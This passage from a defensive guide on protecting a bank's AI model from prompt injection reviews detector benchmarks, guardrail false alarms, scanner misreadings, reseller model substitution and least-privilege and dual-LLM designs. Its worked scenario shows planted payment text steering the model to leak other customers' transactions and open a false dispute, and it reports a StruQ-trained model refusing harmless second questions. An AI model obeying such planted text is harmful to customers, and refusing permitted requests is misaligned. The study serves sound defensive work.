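Because of the base-rate problem, Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025) adjusted each threshold in *PromptShield* until the detector wrongly flagged about 1%, 0.5%, 0.1% or 0.05% of harmless prompts, then counted the attacks it still caught. They doubt that any model provider would accept a detector that blocks 3% of harmless use.

Their test set had about 24,000 prompts. Some were ordinary chat messages, all harmless. The others combined an application's instructions with outside text, which sometimes contained an injection. The team trained its own detectors, PromptShield, on a separate set of 20,000 examples.

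| Detector | Attacks caught at 1% false positives | At 0.1% | At 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 2.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Prompt Guard (Meta) | 12.8% | 9.4% | 1.5% |
| InjecGuard | 20.4% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| PromptShield, DeBERTa (184 million parameters) | 43.2% | 31.5% | 0% |
| PromptShield, Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | 94.8% | 65.3% | 47.5% |

On the bank's million requests, the large PromptShield detector would catch 948 attacks at the 1% setting and raise about 10,000 false alarms. At 0.1%, it would catch 653 and raise about 1,000 false alarms, so 40% of its alerts would be real attacks. At 0.05%, nearly half of its alerts would be real, but it would miss more than half of the attacks.

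PromptShield had an advantage over its rivals because its training and test attacks shared several basic templates, although the connecting phrases differed. The test attacks were therefore more familiar to it than a new attacker's would be. Jacob and colleagues also used the test set to choose the thresholds, and they acknowledge that they should have used separate data. The figures at the strictest setting are also imprecise, because a false positive rate of 0.05% represents at most 12 false alarms among the 24,000 prompts.

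The study covers only part of what the bank needs. It excludes jailbreaks, multi-turn conversations and tool calls. It also assumes that people chatting directly with a model have no reason to inject instructions, so a customer's attempt to override the refund rules falls outside its definition of an attack.

Prompt Guard's detection rate depends heavily on the test data. Meta reported that it caught 71% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate, but on the PromptShield test it caught 12.8% at about the same rate. At the usual threshold of 0.5, it caught 22.8% of the attacks in that test and wrongly flagged 2.9% of harmless prompts. Jacob and colleagues had to raise the threshold to 0.99988 to bring false positives down to about 1%, so the detector's score is not a reliable estimate of the probability that a prompt is an attack.

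The same caution applies to "decision models", a new group of fast, cheap classifiers that began with TypeSafe's Jev and now includes products from OpenAI and Cloudflare. *Benchmarking AI decision models against traditional guardrails* (Cyril, 2026), an October article from Red Hat, compares Jev with the company's existing guardrails on safety performance, cost and delay. *How To Use Decision Models for Evals* (Saha, 2026) warns that people often leave the threshold at 0.50 without checking whether it suits their task.

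### Which kinds of guardrail do best?

*Adversarial Prompt Evaluation*, published in February 2025 by Zizzo, Cornacchia and colleagues at IBM, compares 15 defences, mainly against jailbreaks, using attacks and harmless prompts from more than 20 datasets. The table shows results for six of the defences on a combined set of about 2,200 attacks and 19,900 harmless prompts. The false positive rates are calculated from the published precision and recall.

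| Defence | How it works | Attacks caught | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangKit | Similarity to known attacks | 44.8% | 1.7% |
| ProtectAI v2 | Small classifier | 27.4% | 1.1% |
| Llama Guard 2 | Language model trained to judge safety | 69.3% | 1.5% |
| Granite Guardian 3.0 | Language model trained to judge safety | 92.1% | 3.6% |
| Vicuna 13B | General model's own refusals | 60.7% | 6.9% |
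| NeMo-style check | General model instructed to vet prompts | 79.1% | 50% |

Granite Guardian caught the most attacks of these six, but IBM both makes it and ran the test. The NeMo-style check caught more attacks than Vicuna's own refusals but flagged half the harmless prompts. Vicuna is an open-weight model from 2023, and a current model would probably make a much better judge. Still, the result shows why the bank should test a judge on harmless traffic before letting it block anything.

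A guardrail that catches many attacks may still add little protection. In the survey *SoK*, Wang, Ji and colleagues (June 2025) tested guardrails in front of Llama 3 8B with nine kinds of jailbreak. Without a guardrail, 23.7% of attacks succeeded on average. Llama Guard, checking only the prompt, blocked about 30% of the attacks but lowered the success rate by just one percentage point, to 22.7%, because the model would have refused most of the blocked attacks anyway.

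The most effective guardrail in that study, GuardReasoner, reasons before it decides, and it cut the attack success rate to 13.5%. SmoothLLM, which makes small random changes to a prompt, raised the rate to 30.3%. Wang and colleagues suspect that these changes mainly help against attacks that depend on an exact string of characters.

Wang and colleagues also ranked the guardrails by a combined score that gave equal weight to five measures, including memory use and delay. Meta's Prompt Guard came first even though it missed about 60% of the attacks. The bank would do better to reject any guardrail that misses too many relevant attacks, then compare the rest on measures such as memory use and delay.

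Newer harm filters score much better than some older ones. In *TRACE*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 18 harm filters on English and Chinese prompts and responses. The best F1 score was 91.2% for prompts and 86.1% for final responses. Llama Guard 4, from the family of filters Cloudflare's gateway uses, scored 66.5% and 62.9%. These tests concern harmful content, so they don't show how well the filters detect prompt injection. Wang and colleagues found that guardrails based on language models were only modestly good at catching injections.

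Model size made little difference to the performance of some newer filters. YuFeng-XGuard's 0.6-billion-parameter version had an F1 score of 88.2% on prompts, and its 8-billion-parameter version had 88.3%. But in *PromptShield*, the large detector was far better than the small ones. The tasks were different, and F1 may also miss an advantage of larger detectors that appears only when false alarms must be kept very low.

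Wu and colleagues also tested whether the filters could quote the text that justified each verdict. The best filter scored below 15% on a measure of how closely its quotations matched the correct passages. Staff who review an alert may therefore have to read the whole message to find out what triggered it.

The best setting depends on which error does more harm. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* recommends more permissive guardrails for consumer chat and stricter ones for high-stakes uses. It was produced in partnership with NVIDIA, which makes some of the models tested. The bank's assistant has both kinds of use. Wrongly blocking a question about card fees annoys a customer for little benefit, while a missed attack could open a dispute. The bank could use a permissive setting for general questions and a strict one for tool calls that change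 an account.

### Checking the prompt and response together

Some guardrails can judge either the prompt alone or the prompt together with the model's response. Wang and colleagues compared these options on 1,000 prompts that sounded dangerous but were harmless. WildGuard, a language model trained to detect harm, wrongly flagged more than 10% of them when it read only the prompts and less than 5% when it also read the responses.

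This makes sense because a response can be clear even when the prompt is ambiguous. A customer who asks how criminals forge identity papers may want to spot a fake or make one. If the response describes the signs of a fake, nothing harmful happened, whatever the customer intended.

Reading the response as well as the prompt did not improve WildGuard's protection in this test. Jailbreaks succeeded 15.8% of the time when it read both and 14.3% when it read only the prompt. The customer also waits longer, because the guardrail has to wait for the response. Reading both may not always reduce protection, since Anthropic's exchange classifier also does so and was more robust than its predecessor.

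A check on the final response can also come too late when the assistant has tools, because the bank's server may already have opened the dispute.

### Why scores fall on unfamiliar text

A classifier learns whatever features separate attacks from harmless prompts in its training data. If many attacks contain the word "ignore" and few harmless prompts do, the classifier can reduce its training errors by treating the word as a sign of an attack. It then makes mistakes when customers use the word innocently or attackers leave it out.

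Zizzo and colleagues measured the effect with classifiers they trained themselves. They tested each one on held-out prompts from the datasets used in training, then on prompts from other datasets. The false positive rates are again calculated from the published figures.

| Classifier | Attacks caught, familiar data | Unfamiliar data | Harmless prompts flagged, familiar data | Unfamiliar data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
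| Random forest (based on individual words) | 61.8% | 39.6% | 0.06% | 0.02% |
| BERT | 91.7% | 74.7% | 0.5% | 3.1% |
| GPT-2 | 85.9% | 75.5% | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| DeBERTa | 96.3% | 91.0% | 0.4% | 2.9% |

DeBERTa's detection rate fell only slightly, but its false positive rate rose about sevenfold. A buyer who looked only at detection rates would have missed the larger problem. Even so, the small classifiers often did as well as much larger models on unfamiliar data. Zizzo and colleagues suggest that public datasets may already cover most kinds of attack, or may be too limited to reveal an advantage of larger models. The unfamiliar set had only 376 attacks, which is too few to settle the question.

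Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, tested whether particular words trigger false alarms. They ran five guardrails on nearly 4,000 ordinary harmless prompts and on 113 harmless prompts containing words common in attacks. They then removed those words from the 113 prompts and retested them.

| Guardrail | Ordinary harmless prompts flagged | Harmless prompts with trigger words flagged | Same prompts without the words |
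|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| Lakera Guard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| Fmops | 65.3% | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 65.9% | 87.6% | 86.7% |

Trigger words clearly contribute to false positives in ProtectAI v2 and Prompt Guard 2. They explain much less for Lakera Guard, which still flagged nearly half the harmless prompts after Li and colleagues removed the words. Something else about those prompts, perhaps their subject or phrasing, must also have resembled an attack. Deepset flagged so many harmless prompts of every kind that the trigger words made little difference.

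At the bank, a customer might legitimately ask how to "override" a spending limit before a holiday, but a guardrail that has learned to distrust the word could block the request. Prompt Guard 2 does best in this table, but its false alarm rate may be low partly because it flags fewer prompts of every kind. It also missed most of the attacks from one method in the AdvGuard tests.

Li and colleagues found a related shortcut in models trained to resist injection. They put two harmless questions in one prompt and checked whether the model answered both. In one test, an ordinary Llama 3 model refused the second question 4% of the time, while a version trained with a defence called StruQ refused it 90% of the time. The StruQ model had apparently learned to reject whatever came last, because injected instructions often come at the end of prompts in the training data. A classifier used as a gateway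 guardrail could learn the same shortcut from similar data, although the models tested here were not guardrails.

*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026) compared simple word-based models, language-model classifiers and hybrids across several datasets, and found that none was best on every kind of data. Language-model classifiers did best overall, but a word-based model was competitive on a test with harmless prompts designed to look like attacks. The results also depended on the threshold, because a detector can score most attacks higher than most harmless prompts and still perform badly on one dataset if its threshold was chosen on another.

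The gateway vendor TrueFoundry ran a small test of its guardrails against attacks hidden in security tickets and logs. Potluri (2026), in *What EU SOC teams should ask before trusting AI on security logs*, reports that the guardrails stopped none of nine attack prompts before the model answered. A guardrail that caught 82% of such attacks would almost never miss all nine. Potluri also reports that the guardrails improved the assistant's advice in several cases. But the company ran the scenarios only once with guardrails and once without, and a model can give different advice on identical runs, so chance may explain some of the changes.

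Adaptive attackers defeat guardrails far more often than results on fixed test sets suggest.

### Delay and computing cost

Splunk's *Implementing AI Guardrails* gives typical delays of under 5 milliseconds for a pattern check, 15 to 50 for a classifier and 25 to 150 for a small language model acting as a judge. The median delays in Red Hat's test were fairly close to these figures, but its DeBERTa classifier sometimes took much longer. At the 95th percentile, it took about 14 times as long as the pattern filter. Red Hat ran the test on a laptop, so a server would probably be faster.

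These delays add up, because the question about the March fee takes four checks. If each check took 45 milliseconds and none overlapped with other work, the customer would wait an extra 180 milliseconds. If each had a 5% chance of taking longer than 294 milliseconds, the chance that at least one would take that long is about 19%, assuming the delays are independent.

Most of the guardrails tested by Wang and colleagues added at most half a second, but GuardReasoner took longer. Some prompt checks reduced the average response time, because blocking a prompt can save the time needed to write a long answer. This saving would be small at the bank, where nearly all requests are harmless. Artificial Analysis calls a guardrail "a tax on every request" for this reason.

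Memory use also varies widely. In the comparison by Zizzo and colleagues, the small language-model classifiers used 371 to 548 megabytes, while Vicuna 13B used 26 gigabytes. A larger model may need its own specialised processor, and the bank would need enough processors for its busiest hour. Artificial Analysis measured delay with one request at a time, so its figures exclude the time requests would wait when many customers use the assistant at once.

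### What several layers can add

Defenders don't expect a single guardrail to stop every attack. Akinrele and Gowda say major AI companies generally agree on using layered defences, which combine a model's training with input filters, output checks and monitoring.

The benefit of layering depends on how the layers work together. The table shows results for two detectors on the bank's million requests, assuming that each has the rates from Red Hat's DeBERTa test and that their errors are independent.

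| Rule | Attacks caught | Harmless requests flagged | Alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 823 | 22,800 | 3.5% |
| Block if either detector flags | 969 | 45,000 | 2.1% |
| Block only if both detectors flag | 677 | 520 | 57% |

Real detectors don't make independent errors. Li and colleagues found that the same harmless words can mislead several of them. A second detector trained on similar data would therefore add fewer detections under the "either" rule, and remove fewer false alarms under the "both" rule, than an independent one would. The bank would gain more from combining different kinds of check, such as a text classifier and a rule about which tool calls fit the customer's request.

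Splunk recommends running fast, lightweight checks first. Red Hat suggests using narrow patterns for specific problems, then passing other prompts to the classifier. For example, a pattern for the bank's own access keys could be quick and accurate. The broad pattern filter in Red Hat's test would be a poor first layer because it wrongly flagged 3.3% of harmless prompts by itself.

Layered defenses also make attacks take more attempts. If the classifier detected 82.3% of attempts, an attacker would trigger four or five alerts on average before one attempt got past it, and that attempt would still have to work on the model. If the bank suspended the account after three alerts, the attacker might get only one unflagged attempt, or none.

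Several alerts from the same chat can be more informative than any one of them. If the classifier's errors were independent, only about 0.13% of harmless ten-message chats would produce three or more alerts, while someone who sent ten attacks would almost certainly produce that many. The bank could log single alerts and investigate clusters, which would greatly reduce the number of false alarms staff have to read.

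However, a permanent count of alerts would be a bad basis for suspending accounts. A harmless customer who sent 100 messages over a year would have about a 40% chance of at least three alerts. False alerts also tend to cluster, because a customer asking about a scam may quote suspicious text in every message. A person should review the record before the bank closes an account.

Indirect injection complicates this further because the alert appears in the victim's chat. If the gateway flags a payment description, the bank should investigate the merchant who wrote it rather than the customer who asked about the payment. To do that, the bank needs a log of where each piece of text came from. The log can also help after a missed attack, since the bank can search earlier traffic for the same text and find other customers who received it.

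## What changes when a scan is run through a gateway?

A scan through the bank's gateway tests the model, the system prompt, the tools and the guardrails together. If 6% of attacks succeed, the bank can't tell from that figure whether the model refused the other 94% or a filter blocked them, so it can't predict what would happen if it switched to a cheaper model or loosened a guardrail's threshold.

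### Comparing the layers

The bank can separate the effects of each layer by running the same scan on the provider's bare endpoint, on the endpoint with the assistant's system prompt, and through the gateway. Each run should use the same prompts, dated model version, number of attempts and judge. The bank should also send the same harmless requests through each configuration. The figures below are invented.

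| Configuration | Successful attacks out of 200 | Harmless requests refused or blocked out of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Bare endpoint | 40 (20%) | 5 (1%) |
| Endpoint with system prompt | 24 (12%) | 10 (2%) |
| Through the gateway | 12 (6%) | 35 (7%) |

The gateway halves the number of successful attacks but also blocks 25 more harmless requests. Suppose it logs 160 of the 200 attacks as blocked. That 80% detection rate overstates the gateway's benefit, because only about 12 of those attacks would have succeeded without it, and the model would have resisted the other 148.

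The bare endpoint has no refund rule to break and no system prompt to leak, so tests for either can start only with the second configuration. Adaptive attacks would send different prompts to each configuration, so the bank should compare the layers with a fixed list of prompts and use adaptive attacks only on the complete system.

Promptfoo's *Testing and Validating Guardrails* suggests also testing the guardrail without a model behind it. This saves the cost of model calls and makes it easier to tune a threshold. But a guardrail that passes this test can still fail in the application, which might lose the guardrail's decision in a streamed response or skip the check on a fallback route.

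The attacks also have to be hard enough for the model. In *Quantifying the Safety Tax* (April 2026), Liu compared protective instructions in the prompt with two guardrail libraries, using Claude Sonnet 4.5. Against openly harmful requests, the instructions alone blocked 108 of 110 and each library blocked all 110. A difference of two could easily be chance, so a bank that tested only such requests would learn almost nothing about the libraries. Liu reports that the results changed completely with the type of attack.

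### NVIDIA's scan of the ABC bot

NVIDIA makes both garak and a guardrail library, NeMo Guardrails. Its *LLM Vulnerability Scanning* reports four garak scans of the ABC bot, a sample chatbot. The first scan covered only the model, GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct. NVIDIA added one protection before each later scan: general instructions in the prompt, then "dialogue rails" that refuse unwanted topics, then "moderation rails", in which a language model checks the input and the output. The table shows the protection rate for five of the 12 test groups, which garak calls modules.

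| garak module | Model only | With instructions | With dialogue rails too | With moderation too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "dan" (role-play jailbreaks) | 27.3% | 40.7% | 61.3% | 52.7% |
| "continuation" (finishing a text with a slur) | 92.8% | 69.5% | 99.3% | 100% |
| "malwaregen" (requests for malware) | 50.2% | 92.2% | 93.7% | 100% |
| "snowball" (questions that lead models into false claims) | 34.5% | 82.1% | 99.0% | 100% |
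| "goodside" (attacks published by Riley Goodside) | 32.2% | 32.2% | 66.7% | 66.7% |

A scan of only the finished bot would have shown a 100% protection rate against requests for malware. It would have missed that a few lines of instructions had already raised the rate from 50.2% to 92.2%, and that the dialogue rails then added only 1.5 percentage points.

Adding a layer sometimes made the results worse. With instructions alone, the success rate of the "continuation" attacks rose from 7.2% to 30.5%. Moderation lowered protection on only one module, "dan", from 61.3% to 52.7%. NVIDIA doesn't explain either result. The fall on "dan" may be chance, or the detector may have counted some blocked attacks as successes because it didn't recognise the moderation layer's block message as a refusal.

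Because NVIDIA added the layers cumulatively, its scans can't show what each would do alone. Moderation might have provided most of the final protection without the dialogue rails, in which case the bank could skip writing them. NVIDIA also didn't check whether the guardrails blocked legitimate requests. The model dates from 2023, so the design of the scans is more useful now than the rates they measured.

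In March 2026 NVIDIA drafted a revision of *LLM Vulnerability Scanning* with new scans of the same bot, this time using Llama 3.3 70B. These are five of its 16 modules.

| garak module | Model only | With instructions | With dialogue rails too | With moderation too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "dan" | 16% | 27% | 25% | 100% |
| "promptinject" (direct injections) | 100% | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| "latentinjection" (injections hidden in other text) | 99% | 29% | 99% | 100% |
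| "malwaregen" | 100% | 54% | 100% | 100% |
| "tap" (saved jailbreaks from an automated search) | 0% | 11% | 0% | 11% |

According to the table, instructions lowered protection on 12 of the 16 modules, and the dialogue rails restored it almost exactly to the level of the bare model. That would be strange. It would also be surprising if the bare model had resisted every direct injection, since Krishna and colleagues found that garak's injection probes succeeded 67% of the time against the non-reasoning models they tested, including a Llama model of the same size. A simple explanation is that someone swapped the first two columns. The table alone can't confirm this, but a swap would mean that instructions raised protection on "promptinject" from 10% to 100%, which fits NVIDIA's description of instructions as helpful in the accompanying text.

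The new module percentages are also lower quartiles instead of averages, according to the proposal for the revision, *docs: refresh LLM security scan assets* (Martin, 2026). A figure of 100% therefore means that at least three-quarters of a module's results were perfect, but the rest could be much worse. The draft still does not test harmless requests.

### How a scanner misreads a block

Every reply from a web service has a status code. A code of 200 means the service handled the request normally, 400 or 403 that it rejected the request, 429 that the client has sent too many requests, and 500 or 503 that the service has a fault or is overloaded. A scanner can't rely on this code to recognise a block, because vendors signal blocks differently. Promptfoo's guide gives these examples.

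| Service | What the scanner receives |
|---|---|
| Azure OpenAI, blocked prompt | Error 400 |
| Azure OpenAI, blocked response | Code 200, with a content filter given as the reason for stopping |
| AWS's standalone guardrail service | Code 200, with a field showing that the guardrail intervened |
| Anthropic's classifiers | Code 200, with a refusal given as the reason for stopping |
| Mistral's custom guardrails | Error 403 |

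The gateway from Databricks, a data and AI company, can either block a request with error 400 or remove the offending content and continue.

Misreading these signals can reverse the result of a comparison. In the invented example, the gateway blocked 160 of 200 attacks and 12 of the other 40 succeeded, so the success rate was 6% of all attacks. If the gateway sends its blocks as errors and the scanner discards errors, the rate becomes 12 out of 40, or 30%. The rate without the gateway was 12%, so the gateway would appear to have made the assistant much less safe.

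This can happen with garak, which lets the tester list status codes to skip and leaves unusable responses out of its totals. If every response for one kind of attack is unusable, garak reports 0/0, so the tester can at least see that there is no result.

The opposite mistake is to count every error as a resisted attack. Suppose the gateway has no guardrails, but its rate limit rejects half of the 200 attacks at random. About 12 of the 24 attacks that would have succeeded would be rejected, and the success rate would fall from 12% to 6%, the same drop the real guardrails produced.

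By default, garak retries after a 429 error. But Google's *API errors* lists the same code for an exhausted daily quota, and retrying won't help until the quota resets. garak also stops waiting for a response from a web endpoint after 20 seconds unless the tester changes the limit. A gateway could easily exceed that limit if it holds back a long response while checking it.

Even a scanner that treats errors correctly can produce a misleading report. Strands Agents, an open-source toolkit for building and testing AI agents, excludes failed tests from its attack success rate. Its *Reading the report* says a test has failed if, for example, the target crashed or the attacking model refused to carry out the attack. But its *Scoring attacks* warns that the "passed" field is always true for these tests, so a bank that counted passes would count crashes as successful defences.

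Some blocks arrive as ordinary replies, with a status field beside the response text. If the tester tells garak to read only the response text, the detector never receives the status. It might get only a sentence such as "We were unable to process your message", which a detector that looks for refusal phrases could fail to recognise as a refusal and count as a successful jailbreak. *Empty Output*, by the scanner company Mindgard, warns that empty replies can mislead a judge too.

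Promptfoo can read the guardrail's decision directly, but it treats a missing decision as "not flagged", so a test with a harmless prompt passes even if no guardrail ran. Promptfoo's connector for AWS Bedrock usually reports a decision only when the guardrail intervenes, so a pass on a harmless prompt there doesn't show that the guardrail was on. Promptfoo also has a setting that marks an attack test as passed whenever the guardrail flags it, however the grader scores the response. If the guardrail only labels content without blocking it, the test would pass even though the harmful answer could reach the customer.

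The bank can avoid most of these errors by recording whether the attack succeeded, the model refused, the guardrail intervened or the test produced no valid result. The AI Security Institute's *Scoring Policy*, part of the documentation for its evaluation software, distinguishes refusals from empty responses and invalid formats. Promptfoo recommends reporting the share of indeterminate results, which include timeouts and skipped or partly completed checks. Before a full scan, the bank should send a few attacks it knows the gateway blocks and check that the scanner's log matches the gateway's.

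### Checks that attack prompts leave out

A scan sent to the gateway can't show whether all of the bank's traffic goes there. One team may have kept an old access key for the provider's endpoint, or an application may call the provider directly when the gateway is slow. To check, the bank can try to call the provider from each application's server. The call should fail if only the gateway has a working key and a permitted network route. The bank can also compare the provider's usage records with the gateway's log. If the provider charged for 1,050,000 requests and the gateway logged 1,000,000, some requests are probably bypassing the gateway.

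Attack prompts also don't test what happens when a guardrail fails, because the guardrail normally works throughout the scan. On the test copy, the bank can stop the checking service, then separately slow it until it times out, each time sending a prompt that the gateway normally blocks. The result shows whether the gateway follows its configuration to fail open (let the prompt through) or closed (block it). The test is worth repeating for both input and output checks and for every route to a model. Promptfoo warns that when Google's Vertex AI uses Model Armor, some failures of the checking service let text through unscreened.

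Tool results need their own test because most scanners put the attack in the user's message. The bank should invent a payment description containing an instruction that the guardrail is known to flag, ask about the payment, and look for an alert in the gateway's log. If there is no alert, either the gateway doesn't check tool results or the detector missed the instruction inside a payment description. Sending the same text as a customer message would help show which.

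A test can miss this channel even when the guardrail supports it. Promptfoo's example for Microsoft's Prompt Shields sends an empty list of documents, so it tests only the user's prompt until someone fills in the list. NVIDIA's *Releases* lists checks on tool calls and tool messages as separate additions to NeMo Guardrails, so a bank with an older version or configuration may have neither.

Gateways sometimes cache responses to save money, which can distort a scan that repeats its prompts. If the gateway answers the second to fifth attempts from its cache, the scanner records five identical responses, but the model generated only one of them. The bank should turn caching off for the scan.

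### When a gateway serves a different model

The bank runs its own gateway and buys directly from the provider. Many other companies and researchers buy access from a third party, whose gateway offers models from several providers. The buyer requests a model by name but can't see which model produces the response.

Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested ten commercial gateways of this kind in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*. They put 55 questions on mathematics, science, recent events and geography to 24 models through the providers' official endpoints. They trained a classifier for each model to recognise its responses from features such as correct answers, number of reasoning steps, length and formatting. Then they sent questions through the gateways and measured how often the classifiers attributed the responses to the model named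 in the request.

| Model requested | Official endpoint | Lowest gateway | Highest gateway |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.2% | 46.9% | 95.3% |
| GPT-5 | 97.1% | 13.1% | 97.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.0% | 54.9% | 96.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.1% | 58.2% | 97.1% |

An endpoint that scores 13.1% behaves very differently from the official one, so the results of a scan on either may not apply to the other. The score doesn't mean that the gateway sent 87% of GPT-5 requests to another model, because an added system prompt or different settings could also make responses unrecognisable to a classifier trained on official ones.

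Lin and colleagues also held 25-turn conversations in which they gave the model an identity and a preference and later asked about them. Some gateways lost these details far more often than the official endpoints, perhaps because they silently dropped part of the conversation. On such a gateway, an attack that escalates gradually might fail only because the earlier turns were missing. If the gateway dropped the system prompt, the scan would test an assistant without its rules.

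In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared jailbreak test results from official endpoints with those from "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers that don't disclose where they send requests. They found 17 shadow APIs in use across 187 research papers. Of 24 endpoints at three resellers, 11 failed a test of model identity. Under one published jailbreak, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a harmfulness score of 0.90 on the official endpoint and about 0.67 through the resellers. In another test, GPT-5-mini scored 0.04 through one reseller and 0.02 on the official endpoint.

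Zhang and colleagues conclude that resellers can make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is. Their evidence that a model can look more dangerous is weaker, because a difference of 0.02 on 100 requests could be chance. The Gemini endpoints also passed the identity test, although they answered only about 37% of medical questions correctly, compared with 84% for the official endpoint. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers had reduced the model's reasoning to save money. A less capable model may fail to understand a disguised request, and a scan would record that failure as resistance.

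Newer models have the same problem. In November 2026, Wu, Zhao and colleagues tested 20 resellers of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 (*What the Middleman Delivers*, 2026). They asked each model 25 questions, five times each, and compared the answers with those from the official endpoints. Nine resellers, including seven of the ten cheapest, differed on at least one model. At the worst reseller, Opus 5 answered 41% of the questions correctly, compared with 100% on the official endpoint. Wu and colleagues didn't choose the resellers at random, so nine in 20 isn't an estimate for the whole market.

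Some resellers may also add their own instructions. For the same question, the official endpoint reported 36 input tokens and two resellers reported 4,416. Wu and colleagues consider this consistent with a hidden system prompt, though the resellers could also have altered the token counts. If there is a hidden prompt, a scan of the "bare" endpoint runs with the reseller's instructions already in place, and an extraction attack might recover those instead of the bank's. Four resellers also returned requests to use a tool, although Wu and colleagues had disabled tools.

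When Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison 11 to 18 days later, seven of 35 combinations of reseller and model had gained or lost a flag. Some of the seven had been close to the threshold, but two large differences for GPT-6 Astra had disappeared. A scan of a reseller's service could therefore be out of date within weeks, even if the buyer had changed nothing.

A buyer can check whether a gateway has substituted another model by sending the same questions to the gateway and the official endpoint. *KBF* (2026) describes a test that uses questions at the edge of a model's knowledge, where its mistakes are as distinctive as its correct answers. The test detected all 155 substitutions that would have saved a reseller money and raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a model with itself.

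Substitution is harder to detect when a gateway swaps the model for only some requests, and *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) proposes a method for detecting it. In simulations where the cheaper GPT-6 Luna gave a quarter of the answers sold as GPT-6 Astra's, Wu and colleagues' own test detected the substitution only 4% of the time. Zhang and colleagues recommend spreading identity checks through a long experiment, since a gateway could switch models after an initial check. For a scan, the tester should also save each response with its time, endpoint and reported model name, so that a later discrepancy doesn't cast doubt on every result.

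## What limits the harm when an attack gets past the guardrails?

If the merchant's payment description gets through the gateway unflagged and the model follows the instruction in it, the damage depends on what the bank has allowed the assistant to do.

### Three positions

Model developers mainly try to make such failures rare by training models to resist injection. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* gives a success rate of about 0.1% for single attempts against Claude Opus 4.7 on a Gray Swan benchmark, and 5% to 6% after 100 adaptive attempts. Anthropic calls these defences strong but expects that protection inside the model will never be completely effective. It advises developers to restrict the agent's environment before trying to influence the model's behaviour.

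Gateway and firewall vendors want to inspect traffic at several points and detect attackers early. Meiri argues that blocking only the final attack leaves a gap, because the attacker may have probed the assistant first. Akamai studied more than 170 assistants and found that an assistant that resists a direct request for sensitive data may still reveal its tools and limits. Akamai's detector for such probing was not yet available in August 2026, so Meiri's argument did not include a detection rate.

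Others start from the assumption that the model will be fooled. In OWASP's (2026) announcement of its new list, Steve Wilson calls for "enforceable controls around what these systems can access, decide and do". According to Infosecurity Magazine, the list itself describes this as the most effective approach to prompt injection. David C wants developers to concentrate on deterministic safeguards (ordinary code that applies the same rule every time) and to beware of any product that claims to "stop" injection. He writes that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

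The camps' recommendations overlap a good deal. David C also recommends techniques that make injection harder, and logging failed tool calls, since an attacker will probably need several tries. The camps disagree about which defence the bank should depend on when the others fail.

### The same injection with more and less access

Suppose the planted text contains instructions to collect other customers' transactions, send them to the merchant, and open a dispute against a rival shop. The table compares two versions of the assistant, and the model follows the instructions in both.

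| What the planted text asks for | Broad access | Read-only access to one customer's record |
|---|---|---|
| Other customers' transactions | The lookup tool accepts any account number, so the assistant fetches them | The server takes the account from the customer's login, so the assistant can't fetch them |
| Sending data to the merchant | The assistant uses the bank's email tool | There is no email tool, though a link in the reply might still carry this customer's data |
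| A dispute against a rival | The assistant opens it | There is no tool for opening disputes |
| A false explanation of the fee | The customer may believe it | The customer may believe it |

A scanner that checks only whether the model followed the planted text would report the same attack success rate for both versions, while one that checks the bank's records for harmful actions would find a large difference between them.

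The narrower version follows the principle of least privilege, under which each component gets only the access its task requires. Infosecurity Magazine reports that OWASP advises minimising the number of tools, what each tool can do, and its permissions. The bank's server has to enforce these limits, because an injection can override a rule in the system prompt.

Customers can then no longer open disputes by chat. The bank could instead put a button beside each payment that opens its ordinary dispute form, which is less convenient but keeps the service available. It should also remove outside links and images from the assistant's replies, because an attacker can use them in an injected reply to carry data away.

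David C passes on a stricter rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista on X. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. The merchant has no right to open disputes on the customer's account, so the assistant would lose that right as soon as it read the merchant's description. This would stop the attack, but it would also stop the assistant from helping a customer dispute a strange payment, which is probably the most useful thing a dispute tool could do.

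### Separating the reader from the actor

More elaborate designs try to keep the tool while preventing the merchant from influencing it. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six of them. Their principle is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action.

In the most restrictive design, the model only chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results. For example, when a customer asks about the March fee, the model selects "show fees for March" and the bank's website displays them. Instructions hidden in the merchant's text can't affect the model because it never reads that text, but this also means the assistant can't explain the fee.

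A looser design lets the model read the results, but only after it has committed to a plan. For the fee question, the plan is to read the transactions and then answer. Planted text can't add a dispute to that plan, although it can still distort the answer. If the customer had asked for a dispute, the plan would include one, and planted text could change its details.

The "dual LLM" design, which Willison proposed in 2023, goes further by using two models. Suppose a customer writes, "Dispute the payment to the gym I left."

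1. A privileged model, which can call tools, reads the customer's request but no payment descriptions.
2. It asks a quarantined model, which has no tools, to find the gym payment.
3. The quarantined model reads the descriptions and picks a payment. Ordinary software stores the answer under a label such as "payment A".
4. The privileged model asks to open a dispute for "payment A", without seeing what the label stands for.
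5. The software substitutes the real payment number and calls the dispute tool.

An instruction in a payment description never reaches the model that chooses the tools. It can still make the quarantined model pick the wrong payment, and the bank then opens the kind of dispute the customer requested, but against the wrong shop.

### Tracking where data came from

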